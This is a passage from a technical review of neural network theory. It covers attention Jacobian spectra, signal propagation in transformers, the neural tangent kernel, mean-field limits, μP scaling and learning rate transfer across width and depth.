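The singular values of the Jacobian J are the products of each singular value of the first factor with each singular value of the second. The norm of the first factor tends to 1. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the squared norm of the second tends to (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. In this model, ‖J‖ therefore converges to a constant, which is 5.3 for ten layers. The mean squared singular value is only of order 1/T, because nearly all input directions involve differences between tokens.

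Removing the gap does not produce isometry. When T = n and both factors are rescaled to have mean squared singular value 1, the squared singular values of each factor have relative variance L. The products of one squared singular value from each factor then have relative variance (1 + L)² − 1 = L(L + 2), which is 120 for ten layers.

In a real layer, A depends on X, which adds a term to J. Moving token x_i by a unit vector can change a score by about 1, and the output then changes by roughly A_ij times a vector of length √n. For uncorrelated tokens with coordinates of order 1, this term has norm of order √n/T. It is negligible when the number of tokens T grows in proportion to the width n. If T is fixed, the term grows without limit as n increases, but it affects too few directions to dominate the mean squared singular value. The sensitivity of attention therefore has no fixed bound. *Exact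 Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) notes an earlier proof that unconstrained self-attention is not globally Lipschitz.

### Why few heads give a non-Gaussian limit

Each attention score is a sum of n products divided by √n, so it converges to a Gaussian random variable rather than a constant. All n coordinates of a token's output share the same attention weights, so averaging over coordinates does not remove this randomness. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* proves that averages over neurons converge to a random value that depends on the scores. The outputs are Gaussian given the scores, so their overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances.

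Suppose one attention head, meaning one attention matrix with its own weights, acts on two uncorrelated tokens of mean square 1. If the first token gives weight A to itself and 1 − A to the other, its output has variance A² + (1 − A)². This variance lies between ½ and 1, and its relative standard deviation over draws of the scores is about 20%. With H independent heads, the relative standard deviation falls to about 20%/√H, or 6% for 12 heads, and it vanishes only as H goes to infinity. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the same 1/√H rate for a Jacobian-based measure of how much each position influences the output.

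Dividing the scores by n instead of √n, as Agazzi and colleagues do, also removes the randomness, because the scores then have deterministic limits. With independent W_Q and W_K these limits are zero, so every token attends equally to all the others.

The simulations in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* used four tokens and widths from 16 to 1,024. The output distribution approached the predicted mixture as width grew, and at width 256 the prediction was accurate for both 1 and 256 heads. The theorem covers one layer, and extending it to several remains open.

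For a fixed number of tokens and heads, ‖J‖ is not self-averaging, because the random attention weights affect both terms of the Jacobian. Even ‖A‖ alone varies. With two tokens, for example, it is 1 if each attends equally to both and √2 if both attend only to the first.

### Whole transformers at initialization

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated the mean squared singular value for transformers that alternate attention with two-matrix ReLU branches. The calculation assumes uniform attention and uses a simplification by Cowsik and colleagues in which all pairs of tokens are equally similar. Suppose each ReLU branch adds a to the mean square of the signal and each attention layer adds o. After b pre-norm blocks the mean square is about (a + o)b. Uniform attention hardly contributes to the average stretch, so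 the gain of a block is about 1 + a/((a + o)b), and the product grows as

b^ζ, with ζ = a/(a + o).

In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the standard initialization gives ζ = 2/3.

Some recent designs replace layer normalization with a function such as tanh or the error function, applied to each coordinate. As the signal grows, the share of coordinates where the function is steep falls as 1/√b. The gain is then 1 plus a constant times 1/√b, and the product of the gains grows as the exponential of √b, faster than any power of b. However, these designs keep tokens more distinct. In the theory, the similarity between tokens settles below 1, whereas under pre-norm it tends to 1.

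Alekseev compared the theory with an untrained 128-block vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images. In the middle and deep blocks, the typical error was usually below a factor of 1.25. In short training runs, the pre-norm models learned at about the same rate at every depth tested, while models with the error function failed beyond some depth. The exact depth of failure is uncertain because each configuration had only one run.

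*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that tokens become nearly identical after 12 layers at initialization, and prevents this with dropout or by scaling the output of each of N blocks by 1/√N. Larger attention scores can also prevent it, but they risk the opposite failure, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to the same few others regardless of the input. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) maps both regimes for a 60-layer BERT, a text-encoding transformer, and reports that models initialized in either regime fail to train.

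### Measurements in trained language models

Training changes the weights, so these limits need not hold afterwards, but the near-identity blocks that pre-norm produces at initialization seem to persist. *Transforming Rank* cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues in which the block Jacobians of deep layers in trained pre-norm models approach the identity. Removing any one of those layers barely reduces performance. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tracked the logarithmic stretch per layer across training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. The average over depth settled early, but the values for individual layers kept changing.

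*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact block Jacobians in trained Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, with 1,000 samples for each of 32 layers and widths of 2,560 or 4,096. Each computation used a context of one token. The attention matrix is then the number 1 for every input, so these Jacobians cannot show the spectral gap or the √n/T term.

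## What the limits say once training starts

How much of the theory of random networks still applies during training depends on how the learning rates and output weights scale with width. Under one scaling, the hidden weights move so little that training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. Under another, the updates to each weight matrix have a spectral norm comparable to that of the matrix itself, so the network learns new features and its weight matrices can develop outlier singular values.

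### Why the tangent kernel stays constant

Take a network with one output f, training inputs x_1, …, x_m with targets t_i, and the loss ½ Σ_i r_i², where r_i = f(x_i) − t_i. A small gradient step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η Σ_i r_i ∇f(x_i), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all parameters. To first order, the output at any input x then changes by

δf(x) = −η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) r_i, with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

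Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel Θ in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, in the infinite-width limit, it is deterministic at initialization and stays constant during training.

To see why, write each hidden weight as σ_w ω_ij/√n and train ω_ij, which starts as a standard Gaussian. The derivative of f with respect to ω_ij is

(σ_w/√n) e_i x_j.

The activation x_j has order 1, and the backpropagated derivative e_i has order n^(−1/2) because the output weights have that size. The derivative of the output with respect to a hidden weight is n^(−1/2) e_i x_j, which has order 1/n. A hidden matrix has n² weights, so moving each by about 1/n in the right direction changes the output by about n² × (1/n) × (1/n) = 1. At width 1,000, this means moving each of a million weights by about a thousandth of its typical size.

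These movements change each hidden pre-activation by about n^(−1/2). If the activation function is smooth, its slopes change by a similarly small amount. Θ depends on averages of activations, slopes and errors over neurons, so it also stays nearly constant.

Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers a fixed training time and activation functions with a bounded second derivative. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that with squared loss the network stays within order n^(−1/2) of its linear approximation in the parameters throughout training, provided that the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the limiting kernel matrix is positive and η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max).

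For small steps, a constant kernel makes the training errors decay as e^(−ηΘτ) r(0) after τ steps. The average prediction at a new input x, over draws of the initial weights, ends at

Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ t,

where Θ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is the earlier Gaussian-process formula with Θ in place of K and no noise term. The trained outputs are still Gaussian over draws, but Lee and colleagues point out that they do not generally follow a Bayesian posterior.

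"Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent" reports experiments on ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. As the width n increased, the relative change in the hidden weight matrices fell as 1/n, and the relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√n. A residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR-10, followed its linear approximation closely. The approximation error grew with the size of the training set, so a larger dataset needs a wider network to keep the error equally small.

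### How depth affects the kernel

As calculated earlier, the learning rate η must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Θ. The number of steps needed to shrink the slowest component of the error is therefore proportional to the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min.

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how κ changes with depth. The kernel follows the recursion

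Θ_{l+1}(x, x′) = K_{l+1}(x, x′) + F′(c_l) Θ_l(x, x′),

where K_l is the Gaussian-process kernel, F the correlation map and c_l the correlation of the two inputs. At large depth, all pairs of distinct inputs look alike, so the kernel matrix has one value p on its diagonal and another, p′, everywhere else. Its condition number is then

κ = 1 + m p′/(p − p′).

At critical initialization, the recursion gives p = q*L. For tanh, 1 − c_l falls as 2/(F″(1) l), so F′(c_l) ≈ 1 − 2/l. Substituting p′ = a q*L into the recursion gives a = 1 − 2a, so a = 1/3 and κ tends to 1 + m/2. For ReLU, angles shrink as 3π/l and F′(c_l) ≈ 1 − 3/l, so a = 1/4 and κ tends to 1 + m/3. With 1,000 training inputs, the limits are 501 for tanh and 334 for ReLU, and they do not depend on depth.

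| Phase | Kernel matrix at large depth | Condition number | How predictions depend on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | All entries nearly equal | Grows roughly as χ^(−L)/L | The dependence persists at any depth |
| Critical | All entries grow in proportion to L | Tends to a constant | The dependence fades as 1/L |
| Chaotic | Diagonal grows as χ^L, other entries settle | Tends to 1 | The dependence fades exponentially |

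A deep chaotic network should thus fit its training data easily but learn nothing about other inputs. In the tanh network with σ_w² = 2.5 used earlier, the prediction's dependence on a new input is multiplied by F′(c*)/χ = 0.918/1.134 ≈ 0.81 at each layer, so it shrinks by a factor of e about every 4.7 layers. An ordered network could generalize if training it did not take exponentially long.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, over a 20 × 20 grid of weight variances and depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, no better than chance. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth at the predicted scale.

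Schoenholz and colleagues found in 2016 that deep chaotic networks could not even fit their training data. The learning rate may explain why Xiao and colleagues got a different result. They set it to a tenth of 2/λ_max, which falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase, while the earlier runs had a limited number of steps.

*Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) reaches similar conclusions about the loss of information in the kernel. It describes the kernel matrix as nearly constant in the chaotic phase as well, but overlooks the diagonal, which grows as χ^L.

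In MNIST experiments with critical initialization, kernel training and ordinary SGD both worked at 30 layers. At 300 layers, SGD still succeeded but kernel training reached only about 10% accuracy, so the kernel no longer described real training. The constant-kernel theorem takes width to infinity at fixed depth, so it need not apply to such a deep network. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* studies ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. At critical initialization, the kernel's variation between random draws of the weights grows exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio, and the results indicate that the kernel can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase.

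### Neurons as interacting particles

With one hidden layer, we can get a different limit by dividing the output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j·x).

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) analysed this scaling in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* by treating each neuron as a particle at position (a_j, w_j). The output is an average over particles, so it depends only on their distribution. If the learning rate is proportional to n, each particle moves at a speed of order 1, and the particles influence one another only through the errors r_i. As n grows, a deterministic partial differential equation describes how the distribution evolves.

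A linear example shows how the two scalings differ. Let φ be the identity, with a single training input x = 1 and target 1, and start a_j and w_j as independent standard Gaussians. A gradient step changes a_j by −ηr w_j and w_j by −ηr a_j. With small steps, training therefore multiplies every a_j + w_j by e^s and every a_j − w_j by e^(−s), where s is the sum of −ηr over the steps. Both have mean square 2 at the start, so the output becomes

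f(1) = ½(e^(2s) − e^(−2s))/1 = sinh(2s).

The network fits the target when sinh(2s) = 1, or s = 0.44. At any large width, a_j + w_j then grows by 55% and a_j − w_j shrinks by 36%. With division by √n, a network whose initial output is zero fits the target when √n sinh(2s) = 1, so at width 10,000 these two quantities change by only 0.5%. The tangent kernel is proportional to the average of a_j² + w_j², which rises by 41% under the first scaling and by 0.005% under the second.

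### The maximal update parametrization

For deeper networks, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu) classifies all scalings in which the output multipliers, initial variances and learning rates are powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the output, the infinite-width limit gives either feature learning or kernel regression, but not both. According to *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025), feature learning means that one SGD step changes each entry of the last hidden layer by an amount of order 1. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is essentially the only scaling that makes every layer's updates as large as stability allows. In Yang and Hu's experiments, the infinite-width limit of μP outperformed both kernel limits and finite networks on a word-embedding task and on recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples.

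The original derivation uses tensor programs, but *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, by Yang, Simon and Bernstein, gets the same scaling from matrix norms. In a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, if activations have order 1, the input vector x has length about √n_in. We want both the output vector and its change to have length about √n_out.

A random n × n matrix with entries of variance 1/n has a spectral norm of about 2, while its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about √n. A gradient update from one example is

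ΔW = −η e xᵀ,

where e is the backpropagated error. It has only one nonzero singular value, so its two norms are equal. It also stretches x by exactly its spectral norm:

‖ΔW x‖ = ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖.

For this change to have length √n_out, ‖ΔW‖ must be of order √(n_out/n_in). The initial matrix must also have a norm of this order. A larger batch gives a higher-rank update, but Yang, Simon and Bernstein measured an effective rank below 10 for networks of width 300, even with large batches of CIFAR-10 images. The updates also stayed well aligned with the incoming vectors.

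To find the learning rate, suppose that the update changes the loss by an amount of order 1. To first order, this change is the product of the norms of the update and the gradient, because the two matrices are proportional and have low rank. The gradient's norm is therefore about √(n_in/n_out), and the learning rate is the ratio of the two norms:

η ∝ n_out/n_in.

Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. A low-rank update therefore has a norm of about η√(n_out n_in), so η must scale as 1/n_in. The table omits constants and assumes that the hidden layers are wider than the n_0 inputs and d outputs. It expresses tangent-kernel scaling in terms of the actual weights.

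| Layer | Initial variance, μP | SGD rate, μP | Adam rate, μP | Initial variance, tangent kernel | SGD rate, tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/n_0 | n/n_0 | 1/n_0 | 1/n_0 | 1/n_0 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output | d/n² | d/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

### One hidden layer at two widths

In a network of width n with one output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden weight matrix is e xᵀ, where e is the vector of output weights and x is the input to that matrix. This takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output to be 1 and ignores the activation's slope. The length of x is √n, which is 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. Under μP, each output weight has size 1/n, so e has length 1/√n, which is 1/16 and 1/64 at those widths. Standard scaling has the same initial variances as tangent-kernel scaling but a learning rate that does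 not depend on width.

| Scaling | Gradient norm, n = 256 | Gradient norm, n = 4,096 | Learning rate | Update norm, n = 256 | Update norm, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tangent kernel | 16 | 64 | 1/n | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Standard | 16 | 64 | 1 | 16 | 64 |

Standard scaling is unstable at large width unless we lower the learning rate to about 1/n, which makes it equivalent to tangent-kernel scaling in this layer. With Adam under μP, we get an update norm of 0.1 with a learning rate of about 0.0004 at width 256 and 0.000024 at width 4,096.

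Individual weights change little even under μP. An update of norm 1 has entries of size 1/n, while the initial weights have size 1/√n, so at width 4,096 the typical weight changes by about 1.6%. The features still change by an amount comparable to their own size, because the small weight changes all line up with the incoming vector.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein confirmed this in ReLU networks with three weight matrices, trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images at widths from 16 to 4,096. Under μP, the relative change in the features and the relative change in the middle matrix, measured in spectral norm, were each roughly the same at every width. Under tangent-kernel scaling, both fell as 1/√n. Measured in Frobenius norm, the matrix's relative change fell with width under both scalings, so under μP the common remark that weights hardly move in wide networks holds in Frobenius norm but not in spectral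 norm.

### Reusing a learning rate at larger width

If the update norms do not depend on width, the best learning rate should not either. We could then tune a small model and use the result for a large one, a method called μTransfer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that the original study validated it on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and that a 2024 study extended the tests to 10 billion.

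The linear example above shows why this can work. With v for the average of a_j² + w_j², one step of any size gives

f → (1 + η²r²) f − ηr v,
v → (1 + η²r²) v − 4ηr f.

The width appears in neither equation and affects only the starting values. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) cites this property of two-layer linear networks trained on one example, and describes transfer in general networks as still unproved.

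*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) contains the most general proof so far that the best learning rate transfers across widths. It covers deep linear networks whose input and output layers stay fixed. As width grows, their best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant under μP but approaches zero under standard scaling. The proof gives a convergence rate only for the first gradient step, and for later steps it assumes that a single learning rate minimizes the loss.

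*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that transfer is useful only if the best learning rate converges quickly compared with the improvement in performance from extra width. Otherwise, the error from reusing the small model's rate may outweigh the gains from width. Large models also usually train for longer, and small width-dependent corrections can accumulate over many steps. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μTransfer worked mainly early in training, and longer runs required adjustments to weight decay, a term that steadily shrinks the weights.

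The assumption that incoming vectors align with the top singular directions of the updates is also in dispute. If they do not align, the features change by less than ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖, and a larger learning rate would be safe. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large 2024 study that questioned this assumption and found a different scaling that performed at least as well as μP. The 2026 paper also reports that the best learning rate did not transfer for nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors and weights normalized, but transferred almost perfectly under a changed parametrization.

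Some optimizers control the update's spectral norm directly. Muon, for example, replaces the accumulated gradient with a nearby matrix whose nonzero singular values are all about 1. Multiplying this matrix by √(n_out/n_in) gives the scale that the spectral condition requires, without an estimate of the gradient's norm. For a square layer, such an update multiplies the length of every incoming vector by about the same factor, so alignment no longer matters. But the update has full rank, so it can change the bulk of a weight matrix's spectrum as well as its largest singular values.

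### Transfer across depth

It is harder to keep the same learning rate as depth grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which the maximal-update learning rate for plain networks of depth L falls as L^(−3/2). Going from 8 to 32 layers would cut it by a factor of eight. The paper also describes experiments in which hyperparameters transferred across width and depth in convolutional residual networks and vision transformers.

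In residual networks, how much each branch can change during training depends on the exponent α in the branch multiplier L^(−α). When the branches are random, α = ½ is enough to keep their total contribution bounded, as in the earlier calculation. But learned changes in different layers can all push the output in the same direction, and their sum before the multiplier then grows in proportion to L. With α = ½, each branch's learned change must therefore shrink as L^(−1/2) to keep the total bounded. With α = 1, every branch can change by an amount of order 1.

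CompleteP, a parametrization from 2025, uses α = 1. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* describes depth transfer as uncontested for this exponent and unsettled for others, although the layers may learn less diverse features with α = 1. The choice of α also affects the Jacobian J at initialization. For 100 blocks whose branches have mean squared singular value 1, the earlier formula gives 1.15 as the upper end of the bulk for α = 1 and 4.6 for α = ½.

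### The Jacobian after training

Training can make J more predictable. In the linear example, f(x) = Jx, so any network that fits the target has J = 1, whereas at initialization under tangent-kernel scaling |J| stays random at any width. For a nonlinear network, the data provide only a lower bound. If it fits two examples exactly, then somewhere on the line between them

‖J‖ ≥ |t − t′| / ‖x − x′‖.

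This holds at any width and for any initialization.

In the kernel limit, each hidden matrix changes by only about n^(−1/2) in spectral norm. So with a smooth activation function and fixed depth, the spectral norm of the Jacobian from the first hidden layer to the last barely changes throughout training. The full Jacobian from a fixed number of inputs to a fixed number of outputs still changes by order 1, because the small changes in its factors add up across neurons.

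Under μP, the updates are large enough to create outliers. If a hidden matrix with σ_w = 1 receives a first update of norm 2 from one example, its norm rises from 2 to 2 + ½ = 2.5. This follows from the earlier rule for rank-one additions, which applies because the update's directions are nearly unrelated to the matrix's own singular vectors. At width 4,096, the update's Frobenius norm is about 3% of the matrix's. An update of norm below 1 would leave no outlier.

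After a fixed number of steps on fixed-size batches, the rank of the total update does not depend on width. The slopes also depend on each initial weight matrix only through a fixed number of vectors. Only a bounded number of J's singular values can then stay beyond the edge of the bulk, by the same reasoning as for smooth activations at initialization. This argument does not cover training runs with more steps than neurons per layer, and no theorem yet gives the limit of ‖J‖ after training.

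Deep linear networks suggest how a few singular values come to dominate. If consecutive layers satisfy a balance condition, the k-th singular value of J follows

ds_k/dt = −L s_k^(2−2/L) ∂ℓ/∂s_k,

where ℓ is the loss. With ten layers the exponent is 1.8, so a singular value twice as large as another grows about 3.5 times as fast under the same loss derivative. Random initial weights violate the balance condition. Haas and colleagues derive a similar equation without it for networks with fixed gates, but they have to assume that the singular values are well separated and that the singular vectors of partial products line up.

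In an experiment on MNIST, such networks had ten hidden matrices of width 128. After training, the leading singular values had split into two clusters, and the singular vectors of the partial products were more closely aligned than at initialization. Training an ordinary ReLU network also changes its gates, an effect this experiment did not include.

*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) cites reports of low-rank structure and outliers in the Jacobians of trained networks. Some of the evidence in this literature concerns a different matrix, so it does not directly measure ‖J‖. For example, Haas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Oymak and colleagues that found a few large singular values in trained networks, but these were singular values of the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. Their squares are the eigenvalues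 of the tangent kernel.
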